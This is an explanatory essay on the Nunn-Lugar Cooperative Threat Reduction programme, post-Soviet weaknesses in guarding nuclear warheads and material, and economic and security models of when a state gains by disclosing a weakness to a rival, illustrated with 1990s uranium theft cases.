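# Nunn-Lugar and Russia's disclosure of its nuclear security weaknesses: when admitting vulnerability to a rival pays

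## What the Soviet collapse did to nuclear security, and what Nunn-Lugar offered

Nunn-Lugar, formally Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), is the name for American assistance that helped the successor states of the Soviet Union secure and dismantle their nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It is named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who sponsored the December 1991 law that began it. The work later spread across several American departments, and "CTR" alone now means the Defense Department's share. The nuclear work in Russia lasted a little over twenty years.

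Russia and the United States had spent four decades preparing to fight each other, and American specialists could hardly help guard a Russian storeroom without learning how poor its locks were. By accepting this help, Russia therefore disclosed a custody weakness, meaning poor control over its own dangerous things rather than a lack of fighting power. Any state with such a weakness, including one that was losing control of an AI system, would have to judge when admitting it to a rival is in its interest. For Russia, the answer depends a good deal on what had gone wrong with its nuclear security and what the Americans offered to do about it.

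### A system that guarded people more than material

The Soviet Union protected its bomb material mainly by controlling the people who worked with it. The fullest contemporary description is the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia* (1994), a secret cable to Washington. The most sensitive material was kept in ten closed cities, each with 45,000 to 100,000 or more residents and 40 to 150 kilometres from the nearest open city. A guarded outer fence surrounded each city, including its farms, schools and hospitals, and kept residents in as well as strangers out. Until the later 1980s very few residents could travel even within Russia, and when the authorities let one member of a family go, the others had to stay behind. Truck drivers bringing supplies either unloaded at the boundary or handed their vehicles to drivers who worked only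 inside.

The security services also limited what workers knew. At the plutonium production reactors in Tomsk-7 and Krasnoyarsk-26, one crew loaded and unloaded the fuel, another ran the reactor, and a third extracted the plutonium. The operators did not know the exact composition of the fuel, and the extraction crew knew neither that nor the conditions inside the reactor. None of the workers could calculate how much plutonium should come out, but they knew that the security force could. Fear underlay this system. In 1994, scientists in the closed cities were only beginning to mention the names of colleagues who had disappeared, sometimes with their families.

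The designers of this system expected any thief to be an American spy or saboteur. They assumed that the borders would stay shut and that no black market for stolen uranium could exist. On those assumptions a running count of the material seemed unnecessary, and Russia barely had one. Facilities kept shipping and receiving documents but could not reconcile them with the material they held. A visitor from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, told the embassy that his delegation had found no system of nuclear accounting in Russia. Russian experts took offence at such remarks and replied that their methods had worked almost flawlessly for over forty years. The embassy thought they had a point and advised Americans to say instead that the system needed updating for new threats, which was more accurate and less likely to end the conversation.

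Those threats came from inside. Pay and police control had both collapsed. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) includes a July 1993 letter in which the atomic energy minister told President Boris Yeltsin that the two main weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, had not paid that month's salaries. Two years later, a parliamentary subcommittee chairman wrote of "catastrophic" falls in income at Arzamas-16. A worker with access to uranium now had a reason to steal it, some hope of finding a buyer, and much less fear of the police.

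A panel of President Clinton's science advisers, chaired by the physicist John Holdren, described the results in a secret report of March 1995 that the Clinton Presidential Library (1995) has since released in part. In several known cases, people had walked off with kilograms of weapons-usable material, and nobody noticed until long afterwards. Staff widely ignored the rule that no one may handle such material alone. At one site, the fence around the guardhouse was there to stop the guards from stealing bread from the bakery next door. Under the planned economy, a plant that beat its quota had good reason to hide the surplus in case it fell short in a later year, so some sites held stocks that Moscow did not know about, possibly hundreds of kilograms or even tonnes. Near Murmansk, a thief walked through a hole in a naval depot's fence, sawed off a padlock, and left with several kilograms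 of submarine fuel. The police caught him only six months later, when he tried to sell it.

### Warheads and loose material

Both warheads and weapons-usable material were at risk, and different Russian organisations controlled them. Finished warheads belonged to the Defence Ministry, whose 12th Main Directorate (the 12th GUMO) stored and guarded them. Weapons-usable material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium that can go into a bomb without further enrichment or reprocessing. Most of the material outside the warheads belonged to the atomic energy ministry, Minatom (later the state corporation Rosatom), which ran the weapons laboratories and production plants. The navy kept its own reactor fuel, and some research institutes, such as the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, answered to neither ministry. The domestic counterintelligence service, an heir of the KGB, still ran security in the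 closed cities. The embassy noted that the service's officers still worried mainly about foreign governments, including the American one.

The warheads alarmed Washington first. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons at the end of 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* (2004). More than 11,000 were strategic weapons that could reach the United States; the rest were tactical weapons such as artillery shells, torpedoes and short-range missiles. A CIA list of September 1991, which Blanton and Savranskaya also published, put 3,429 of the strategic warheads outside Russia. Kazakhstan had 104 large missiles with ten warheads each, Ukraine had 176 missiles with a total of 1,240 warheads, and Belarus had 81 single-warhead mobile missiles. These missiles carried 2,361 warheads in all, and bombs and cruise missiles for bombers would account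 for most of the rest.

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said on television that December that even if Moscow kept control of 99 per cent of 25,000 warheads, 250 would still be loose. As far as anyone has established, none got out. Officials in the successor states reported that all the tactical weapons were back in Russia by the end of 1992. The strategic weapons were back by the end of 1996. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a former national security adviser to Yeltsin, alleged that Russia could not find 100 small portable nuclear charges, but he soon appeared to withdraw the claim.

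Loose material was a more persistent problem than warheads. Holdren's panel estimated that the former Soviet Union held about 170 tonnes of plutonium and 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Roughly half was in weapons, which the panel considered well guarded. The rest was at some 100 sites outside the Defence Ministry, which the panel considered poorly guarded. The panel had less evidence about the warheads, because American specialists had by then visited many of the laboratories but had almost no access to warhead depots. Still, warheads are easier to keep track of because they are large, numbered and held by the military, while uranium can sit forgotten in a drawer. Several Russian institutes found stocks they had not known they owned.

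The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gave a similar total six years later. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001) it put the material at risk of theft in Russia at 603 tonnes, spread over 252 buildings at 40 sites. The material was not very radioactive, and one or two people could carry it. GAO estimated that a bomb needs as little as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, and that the 603 tonnes would make almost 40,000 bombs. The best-known smuggling case of the period, on a flight from Moscow to Munich in August 1994, involved only about 350 grams of plutonium, less than a twentieth of what a bomb requires, but without an inventory nobody could say what else was missing.

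### The law and the umbrella agreement

Nunn and Lugar attached their proposal to the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*, a bill mostly about transferring surplus American tanks and guns to NATO allies. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December 1991, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. The law let the president move up to $400 million from existing Defense Department funds to help destroy Soviet weapons, transport and safeguard them before their destruction, and set up "verifiable safeguards" against their spread. The Defense Department was to run the programme.

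Not everyone liked the idea. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012) records the two main complaints: that this was foreign aid out of the defence budget, and that every dollar spent on old Soviet weapons would free a rouble for new ones. Congress wrote its answer into the law. Before any money could go to a recipient, the president had to certify that its government was committed to six things:

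- investing substantially in the dismantling from its own resources;
- forgoing military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons it destroyed;
- not reusing their nuclear components in new weapons;
- helping the United States verify the destruction;
- complying with arms control agreements;
- respecting human rights, including those of minorities.

Congress also told the administration to use American technology and technicians as far as feasible, and allowed for repayment in oil or minerals.

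The United States could not release money until each recipient had signed a legal framework, called an umbrella agreement. Russia signed on 17 June 1992. The *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992; SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement") exempted the aid from Russian taxes and customs duties, gave visiting American officials legal protections close to those of embassy staff, and waived most Russian claims against them for accidents. It ran for seven years, and either side could leave on ninety days' notice. The Defense Department was responsible for carrying it out on the American side. Minatom was responsible for nuclear weapons on the Russian side, although the Defence Ministry held the warheads. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the Pentagon's official history, says the United States worked by responding to specific requests, which let Russia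 choose what to ask for.

Nunn-Lugar started slowly, but not for lack of money. GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) reported that in July 1992 most of the $400 million had still not been assigned to specific projects. Material protection fared worst. Congress authorised $1.6 billion for Nunn-Lugar in its first four budget years, for all four recipient states, while the two main programmes for protecting material in Russia received $47 million between them. Holdren's panel conceded that until late 1994 critics could fairly say that American cooperation had not made a single kilogram of weapons-usable material safer.

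Part of the trouble was that the Energy Department, which knew about nuclear material, had to spend the Defense Department's money. The Clinton administration ended that arrangement in the 1996 budget. Defense kept CTR, with its work on missiles, submarines and warheads. Energy took over the Material Protection, Control and Accounting (MPC&A) programme, and the State Department took over grants to weapons scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills abroad. The division between Defense and Energy was never quite clean, since Energy also improved security at some of the Russian navy's warhead sites. Energy's work also stayed under the 1992 umbrella agreement, as the text in the National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006) makes explicit.

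### What the aid consisted of, and why access came with it

Early spending on warhead security went to transport, because thousands of warheads had to travel by rail to storage or dismantlement. The Defense Department supplied armoured blankets to shield warheads from attack, containers, safer railcars, and emergency vehicles for accidents. Later it paid for the journeys, including 45 trainloads in 2004. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress had appropriated about $355 million for weapons transport security by 2011. For the storage sites, the department bought perimeter fencing as a quick fix, then alarms and computerised systems to keep track of warheads.

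The MPC&A programme usually worked in two stages. The first, called "rapid upgrades", involved bricking up windows, installing stronger doors and locks, putting tamper-evident seals on containers, and requiring two people to be present whenever anyone handled material. The second completed the system with motion detectors, cameras, a central alarm station and an accounting database. At the Mayak plutonium plant, GAO found more than 5,000 containers of plutonium, each with a bar code and a seal, stored in trenches under interlocking one-ton concrete blocks. The Energy Department built below American standards so that the budget would cover more buildings, and designed the systems to stop a single employee or a small gang, not terrorists with explosives. Even so, it had spent about $558 million by the end of the 2000 budget year and expected to spend a total of $2.2 billion by 2020.

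Very little of this aid reached Russia as cash. The Defense Department interpreted its instructions from Congress strictly and bought almost everything from American suppliers under its normal procurement rules. It then had to show Congress that nobody had sold the goods or put them to another use. So the umbrella agreement gave American officials the right to examine how Russia used the aid, "if possible at sites of their location or use", and to inspect the records for three years after the agreement ended. The words "if possible" left Russia some room, and the two sides still had to agree on procedures, but a government that wanted the full benefit of the aid had to expect American officials to visit its sites.

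The Energy Department had practical as well as legal reasons for seeking access. Its officials told GAO that they needed to enter a building to confirm what kind of material it held, design suitable protection, check that the equipment had been installed properly, and see that the site was using it as intended. The first two reasons matter most for disclosure because they apply before any work begins. Engineers cannot decide what protection a room needs without knowing whether it holds plutonium or low-grade fuel. At Tomsk-7, a project team never verified the material and ended up protecting stock that posed little risk. The department could withhold work where Russia refused entry, and in September 1999 it suspended new projects at six weapons sites for that reason.

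The Energy Department found ways to soften the condition. In April 1994 it let its weapons laboratories deal directly with Russian ones, outside the Defense Department's purchasing rules and without the formal right of audit. The American laboratories contracted for a particular system at a fixed price, bought much of the equipment from Russian firms, and asked for a full demonstration of the finished system. At the Kurchatov Institute this produced a new security system in two months, for under $1 million, around a building with more than 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. From January 2000 the department would also consider photographs, videotape, a visit by a single team member or a site director's written certificate in place of full access. All of these arrangements still gave the Americans some information about the site, but less than audits or full access would have.

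The main dates run as follows.

- December 1991: President Bush signs the Nunn-Lugar law.
- June 1992: Russia and the United States sign the umbrella agreement.
- April 1994: American and Russian weapons laboratories begin direct work on protecting material.
- November 1996: The last strategic warheads outside Russia leave Belarus.
- June 1999: The two governments extend the umbrella agreement.
- February 2003: New agreements give American staff some access to warhead storage sites.
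- June 2013: A narrower framework replaces the umbrella agreement, which Russia had refused to renew, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.
- 2014: Most of the remaining joint work ends after Russia seizes Crimea.

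## When it pays a state to tell a rival about a weakness

Governments usually hide their weaknesses from rivals, and the standard explanation comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two rational governments would fight when war is costly and they should be able to find a settlement both prefer. In one example, two states divide $100, and each would lose $20 by going to war. If both thought the odds were even, each would expect war to leave it with $30, so both would prefer an equal split. But if each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

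The two governments could settle that disagreement by telling each other what they know about their own forces. Fearon argues that they don't because each also wants a good share of the $100. A government that looks strong wins larger concessions, so each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and hide any gap in its defences. Talk alone does not help, because if a state demanded less from any neighbour that announced it was ready to fight, every neighbour would announce it and the state would learn nothing.

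Even strength can be unsafe to reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan might have won concessions without a war by correcting the Russian estimate. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's word alone, and explaining the plan of attack to convince them would have made it less likely to work.

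Between the world wars, Britain relied partly on secrecy to make up for its shortage of war material. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, quote an Admiralty memorandum of 1932 that opposed international inspections because British stocks had fallen to a level that was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know about it. Ministers also worried that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany if it saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

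A weakness in guarding nuclear material differs from a shortage of shells because the rival may suffer from it too. A rival that learns an army is short of shells gains roughly what the army loses, and it has no reason to pay for more shells. If it learns that thieves can walk into a uranium store, it may see an opportunity, but it also has to worry about where the uranium will go. That gives it a reason to pay for a better fence.

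In practice the two kinds of weakness overlap. A foreign engineer who comes to improve a warhead store learns where it is, how it is laid out and when the guards change. Unpaid guards at a nuclear site also suggest that soldiers elsewhere are going unpaid.

The prospect of help creates the opposite temptation, to overstate a weakness. If a rival pays for every broken fence, a government has a reason to report more of them, and its reports are again hard to trust. Donors therefore ask for proof. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) describes a scheme that the World Health Organization (WHO) began in 1996 to supply subsidised meningitis vaccine. To qualify, a country had to show that weekly cases in the affected districts had passed an epidemic threshold. The Energy Department's insistence on entering Russian buildings served a similar purpose,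 as its wasted effort at Tomsk-7 shows.

### What a rival infers from silence

A government may reveal a weakness even by staying silent, through what economists call unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may stay silent but may not lie. Buyers should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not falsify them. If buyers can tell that he is withholding something, their best policy is "extreme skepticism", and his best reply is to tell them everything.

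An example with invented numbers shows how this might work between states. Suppose a country's nuclear storage is equally likely to be good, middling or poor, and experts would score these 90, 50 and 40 out of 100 for security. The country wants to seem as secure as possible. If silence revealed nothing, a rival would give any silent country the average score of 60. A country with good storage would then do better to show it to the rival and score 90. Once the rival expects that, it assumes a silent country has middling or poor storage and lowers its estimate to 45. A country with middling storage then gains by showing its storage too, because it would score 50. Only a country with poor storage stays silent, and the rival gives it 40, the same score it would get by disclosing.

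This reasoning holds only if the rival is sure that the government knows the state of its own stores, the rival can check what the government tells it, and the government loses nothing by telling it. Between rival states, all three conditions often fail.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts even when releasing them would not hurt their firms' earnings. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, summarise the mechanism that economists took from Dye: a manager with no news cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none. In the storage example, suppose there is only an even chance that the government has surveyed its stores. Some silent governments then don't know how good their storage is, and it is worth 60 on average. A rival should therefore score a silent country at 54. Countries with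 middling and poor storage would score only 50 and 40 if they disclosed it, so both keep quiet.

If the rival becomes 90 per cent sure that the survey has taken place, it is less likely to take silence for ignorance. The middling country now discloses, and the poor one gets only 45 by staying silent. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found similarly that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to discover for themselves whether it has news. Russia in the early 1990s could often plead ignorance honestly, since it barely had a running count of its material.

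The next difficulty is checking what a state discloses. Grossman contrasted a diamond's weight, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. Nuclear storage falls somewhere between these. A government can prove that it has a weakness by showing one hole in one fence, but it would have to open every site to prove that it has no others.

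The truth may also be useful to an enemy. Since the early 1980s, economists beginning with Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia have modelled this as a loss to anyone who discloses. Suppose that any country that opens its stores loses 20 points because the rival learns its way around them. The country with good storage still nets 70, so it opens up. The middling country would net only 30, less than the 40 it would get if the rival assumed the worst, so it stays silent, as does the poor one.

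A cost of disclosure doesn't always stop unravelling, though. Bertomeu and colleagues show that when very bad outcomes are common enough, audiences think so poorly of anyone who stays silent that disclosing is still worth the cost. They also found plenty of bad news in the forecasts that company managers publish voluntarily, which models with one fixed, known cost would rule out. They explain this by proposing that the cost varies from firm to firm and that outsiders cannot see it.

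A state's silence is easy to misread when its rival does not see the dangers of disclosure, and Iraq is the most serious example. Coe and Vaynman, drawing partly on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, reasoning much as Grossman's buyers do about an unlabelled box. They were wrong because they did not appreciate how much openness would have endangered the regime.

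### Openness that also exposes

Coe and Vaynman built their general theory around this problem, which they call the transparency–security trade-off. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and a second may respond by attacking or by arming itself. Both would be better off with an agreement that the first state will not arm. The agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating likely to be detected, but if the monitors learn too much, the second state may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes the least openness that would reassure the second state is more than the first can safely allow, so they reach no agreement even though both want one.

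The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what else the visitors would see. Inspecting a large civilian reactor reveals little else, but looking for small-scale work on warhead design could mean visiting many military bases, each with its own secrets. The trade-off is also worse for a closed society, because a rival knows less about it to begin with and a single visit can reveal the state of its economy or the loyalty of its army.

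Negotiators can sometimes limit how much inspections reveal. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This arrangement would let some cheating go undetected, but both governments judged that it would catch enough.

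Arms inspections are meant to reassure a rival, while news that a state's nuclear security is weak will probably alarm it. The same trade-off still applies, because foreign engineers who see the whole site can protect it properly but can also give their air force information that would help it attack. A government with a weakness therefore has to decide how much to show as well as whether to show anything.

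In principle, a neutral body could see everything and tell the rival only what it needs to know. Both sides would have to trust that body, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives them good reason to doubt it.

### A rule for the decision

The unravelling models describe someone who wants to be thought well of. A government with loose uranium may want something else, namely help, and it has to weigh that against being exploited. One inequality can hold most of the considerations so far. A government should disclose a weakness if

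(p₀ − p₁)L + A > (1 − q)eX + R

If a government stays silent about a weakness, it faces a probability p₀ of a disaster that would cause a loss L. The rival already knows about the weakness with probability q, and a rival that knows will exploit it with probability e, doing damage X. The expected loss from silence is therefore p₀L + qeX.

If the government discloses the weakness, the rival is certain to know about it, so the expected damage from exploitation rises to eX. Disclosure also damages the government's standing at home and among allies, a loss of R. In return, help lowers the chance of disaster to p₁, and the government may receive other aid, worth A. Its expected loss is now p₁L + eX + R − A. Disclosure is worthwhile when this is smaller than the expected loss from silence, which gives the inequality above.

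The table works through two cases. All the numbers are invented, and the losses and gains are in the same arbitrary units.

| Term | Meaning | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | Chance of disaster without help | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| p₁ | Chance of disaster with help | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| L | Cost of the disaster | 100 | 100 |
| A | Value of other aid | 2 | 0.5 |
| q | Chance the rival already knows | 0.6 | 0.3 |
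| e | Chance the rival exploits the news | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| X | Damage from exploitation | 50 | 50 |
| R | Cost in standing | 3 | 6 |
| **Gain** | (p₀ − p₁)L + A | **8** | **1.5** |
| **Cost** | (1 − q)eX + R | **5** | **16.5** |

In the first case, help cuts the chance of disaster by six percentage points, which is worth 6, and other aid is worth 2. The expected loss from exploitation is 0.4 × 0.1 × 50, or 2, and the loss of standing is 3. The government has a net gain of 3 and should disclose. In the second case, help is worth only 1 and other aid 0.5, while the expected loss from exploitation is 0.7 × 0.3 × 50, or 10.5, and the loss of standing is 6. The government would lose 15 by disclosing.

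The first result is fairly fragile. It reverses if the chance of exploitation is above 0.25 instead of 0.1, or if help lowers the chance of disaster only to 0.08 instead of 0.04. The second is much harder to overturn. Even if the rival were certain never to exploit the news, the loss of standing alone would exceed the gain. Help that removed the danger would raise the gain only to 3.5. With everything else unchanged, the disaster would have to be sixteen times as harmful for the gain from disclosure to match the losses. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so the rule is most useful for finding out which of them a decision depends on.

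The value of q can differ between a general weakness and its details. A rival may be nearly certain that a country guards its uranium badly but not know which building has the broken lock. Admitting the general problem then reveals almost nothing new, while identifying the building reveals a lot. A government should therefore apply the rule to each piece of information separately, and may well admit the problem but keep the details secret. The 1994 embassy cable and the scientists' 1995 report suggest that Washington already knew a good deal about Russia's general problem.

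The most similar published rule concerns epidemics. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) models a country that finds an outbreak and must decide whether to tell the WHO. Reporting brings medical help but also trade restrictions from frightened neighbours. In the model, the country reports if the restrictions cost no more than the fall in the chance of an epidemic multiplied by the loss an epidemic would cause.

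Those costs can be large. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the disease cost the country. China learned of an unusual pneumonia in Guangdong, later identified as SARS, in November 2002, but did not tell the WHO until February 2003 and kept WHO teams out of the province until April.

Malani and Laxminarayan also found a counterpart to the (1 − q) term. Neighbours often restrict trade on suspicion alone, and a country already under restrictions loses less by reporting. Better diagnostic tests can discourage reporting because they make a report more convincing, so neighbours punish reporting countries more heavily and go easier on silent ones. A rival that wants to hear about weaknesses should avoid treating disclosure more harshly than silence.

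Some evidence suggests that governments respond to these incentives. Laxminarayan and colleagues studied meningitis reports from 54 African countries. In 1988, after an outbreak during the Hajj, Saudi Arabia began to require pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries that reported meningitis risked closer scrutiny of their citizens. Compared with the earlier trend, an additional 5 per cent of countries stopped reporting cases each year. After the vaccine scheme began in 1996, about 6 per cent more countries reported each year.

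Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no such shifts. Using measles as a comparison weakened the evidence for the fall, but the evidence for the rise held up. Reporting also fell much less in the 21 countries of the "meningitis belt", where outbreaks were so common that nobody would have believed a claim to have none, as the rule predicts when q is high. The study is observational, and the WHO also improved its reporting methods in 1996, so the vaccine may not account for all of the rise. The countries also weren't dealing with a military rival, which could do far more harm by exploiting a weakness than a travel restriction would.

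### When the rival will help

All of this assumes that the rival responds with help, which it will do only if the reduction in its own risk is worth more than the cost of helping plus the advantage it gives up by not exploiting the weakness. The rival counts only its own losses. Malani and Laxminarayan made the same assumption about trading partners, who in their model care only about deaths outside the country with the outbreak.

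In the first worked case, if a disaster would cause the rival a loss of 50, help that cuts the chance of disaster by six percentage points is worth 3 to it. The rival should help if it would spend 1 and give up an advantage worth 1, a total of 2. If the disaster would cause it a loss of only 20, the same help is worth just 1.2, and the rival does better to keep its money. The hazard must therefore threaten the rival substantially too. If the danger stays within one country's borders, a rival has little reason to spend anything on reducing it, and may even hope that the disaster happens.

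The advantage a rival gives up by helping is easy to overlook because it need not involve an attack. The rival may gain by leaving its opponent to spend scarce money and attention on the problem. Critics in Congress objected to giving up this kind of advantage when they complained that aid would free roubles for new weapons.

When a rival has a strong interest in helping, the discloser has less to fear. A government that badly wants another country's uranium to stay in storage should hesitate to bribe the guards or provoke a crisis there. The discloser also needs less trust in that government, because it would help even without a promise. But a rival can help and spy at the same time. American engineers could repair a Russian fence and also learn what was behind it, so e stays above zero even when the helper is sincere.

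### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats disclosure as a single decision, but rivals usually deal with each other many times. Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never meet again because that gives the seller the most reason to mislead. Fearon allows that even announcements that require no sacrifice can be informative when similar dealings recur often enough for reputation to matter. A government can also test its rival with a small disclosure. If nothing bad follows, it can lower its estimate of e and risk a larger one. It might accept a loss on the first disclosure to gain that information. Nunn-Lugar's early work on warhead transport carried much less risk for Russia than opening a storage site.

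Repeated dealings do not always make trust safe, as Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a fight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Promising to meet peacefully every week does not help, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate the next week. Likewise, a government cannot safely build trust by disclosing a weakness that would let a rival win outright.

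The rule also treats a government as a single actor, but the harms and benefits of disclosure fall on different people. A ministry with holes in its fences suffers most of the embarrassment, while the whole country benefits from the lower risk of disaster. A laboratory that cannot pay its staff may welcome foreign money that the security service regards as cover for espionage. A government can therefore disclose or hide a weakness even when doing so is bad for the country as a whole.

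During the missile talks of the 1980s, according to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet leadership concluded that its military opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and overruled it. Political upheaval may make such changes of mind more likely. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as the New Books Network summarises it, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. Russia went through a great deal of both in the early 1990s.

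Finally, the rule assumes that the rival believes the disclosure. The rival may suspect a trap, a bid for money, or a small admission meant to hide a larger problem. If it doubts the disclosure, it will offer less help, and p₁ will stay close to p₀. The discloser can remove the doubt by granting access, but this shows the rival more that it could use, which raises X. When the weakness is serious and the rival is suspicious, proving the weakness may expose the government to more harm than the help would prevent.

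## Why Russia accepted American help in the 1990s

By the decision rule, accepting American help made sense for Russia if five things were true:

1. Poorly guarded weapons and material endangered Russia as well as the United States.
2. Washington already knew that Russian nuclear security was weak.
3. Russia could not afford to fix the problem alone.
4. Moscow urgently wanted the warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan back, and the American programme would help to recover them.
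5. The United States seemed unlikely to exploit what it learned.

Russian and American sources most strongly support the claim about the warheads abroad and most weakly support the claim about American restraint. Russia signed the umbrella agreement in June 1992, so thefts or unpaid salaries in 1994 cannot explain why it signed, though they may help explain why the cooperation grew.

### The danger to Russia

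Viktor Mikhailov, the physicist who ran Minatom, negotiated the 1992 agreements and then had to defend them before a suspicious parliamentary committee. Its chairman asked whether the Americans were acting out of pure altruism. According to Harahan, Mikhailov gave two reasons for the deal. Senior officials feared an accident while warheads were being transported, dismantled or stored, which could have serious consequences throughout Russia. And without safe transport and storage, Russia would have to stop dismantling the weapons it had promised to give up.

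Russian officials had grounds to worry about accidents, because the 12th GUMO was moving far more warheads than usual. The rocket forces were already replacing 1,600 to 1,700 ageing warheads a year, and thousands more were being returned from Eastern Europe and the other Soviet republics. General Yevgeny Maslin, who commanded the 12th GUMO, considered transport one of the most vulnerable stages in a warhead's life. Russia first accepted armoured blankets, emergency equipment and kits to make railcars safer. Theft was not among its reasons for accepting help, and while negotiating for the emergency equipment, Russian officials still insisted that their storage sites were secure.

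Russian officials continued to say in public that their nuclear materials and warheads were secure. Early in 1995 Mikhailov told *Yaderny Kontrol*, a Russian journal on nuclear weapons, that weapons-grade material was absolutely safe. Later that year Maslin wrote in the same journal that nobody had grounds for concern about the warheads. Two Russian insiders disagreed in *Can There Be a Balance Between Security Interests and Demands for Transparency*, which the journal published in early 1996.

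Nikolai Filonov, who had commanded a unit that maintained nuclear warheads, wrote that officers who handled warheads went without pay for months and picked and sold mushrooms to feed their families. He asked whether Maslin had considered that serving soldiers might attempt a terrorist act out of despair. Filonov had a stake in the dispute, since he wanted an outside body to supervise the military's weapons and President Yeltsin had just left that job to the Defence Ministry. But he could point out that Maslin himself had admitted to late pay and ageing protection systems.

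The other critic, Alexander Rumyantsev of the Kurchatov Institute, agreed with Mikhailov that Minatom kept good track of finished weapon components, which it could count one by one. But powders and liquids had to be measured, and the old accounting rules made no allowance for measurement error. Rumyantsev also asked why Minatom wanted 100,000 new containers, half of them American-made, if its material was already absolutely safe.

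Filonov's worry about desperate soldiers proved justified. In September 1998, according to PBS, five soldiers from the 12th GUMO killed a guard at the Novaya Zemlya test site, took hostages and tried to hijack an aircraft. The directorate's troops had received pay only through July, and it was helping officers get potatoes and vegetables for the winter in place of cash.

Russia therefore faced a serious danger of its own, but in 1992 its officials talked mainly about accidents while Washington worried mainly about theft. This difference mattered little for warheads in transit, because an armoured, fire-resistant railcar protects against both dangers, but it mattered more for loose uranium, where theft was the main danger and Mikhailov would not admit it could happen.

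### What Washington already knew

By the end of 1994 the thefts of nuclear material were hard to deny. In early 1995 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, counted five serious cases in three years, at least four of them from Russian institutes (*Need for a Safeguards Regime for the Weapon States*).

The earliest known thief was Leonid Smirnov, a foreman who weighed uranium waste at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow. He knew the plant expected to lose some uranium in processing, and he told PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* that a worker could take 3 per cent of the recycled amount without anyone noticing. By the time the police caught him, he had 1.532 kilograms, enriched to 90 per cent. Frontline's *Podolsk, Russia* reports that they found it by accident when they arrested him at the railway station with three friends suspected of an unrelated crime. Frontline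 dates the theft to October 1993, but other accounts put it in 1992. According to Rumyantsev's article, the plant missed it because Russian accounting allowed thefts to pass as normal processing losses.

Thieves stole enriched uranium from naval sites near Murmansk twice in 1993. At Andreeva Guba in July, they clipped an exposed alarm wire, forced a padlock and took two fuel rods containing 1.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 36 per cent. The military prosecutor told PBS that the guard at the alarm post was complicit. Someone noticed that the rods were missing, and the guard soon came under suspicion, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. In November, thieves went through a hole in a depot fence and took 4.5 kilograms enriched to 20 per cent. That theft came to light when an officer asked a colleague whether he knew of any buyers and the colleague reported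 him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material*.

Two cases in 1994 involved material more suitable for weapons. Police caught a St Petersburg butcher trying to sell about 3 kilograms of uranium from the Elektrostal fuel plant. The Natural Resources Defense Council describes the uranium as 90 per cent enriched. The Moscow Times' *Petersburg Arrests 3 for Trying to Sell Uranium* reports that Russian officials announced what appears to be the same case, but told reporters that the uranium was reactor fuel, not enriched enough for weapons. In December, Czech police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of uranium enriched to 87.7 per cent and arrested three men, including a Czech nuclear physicist. Russia could play down a case at home but could not control what the Czechs announced.

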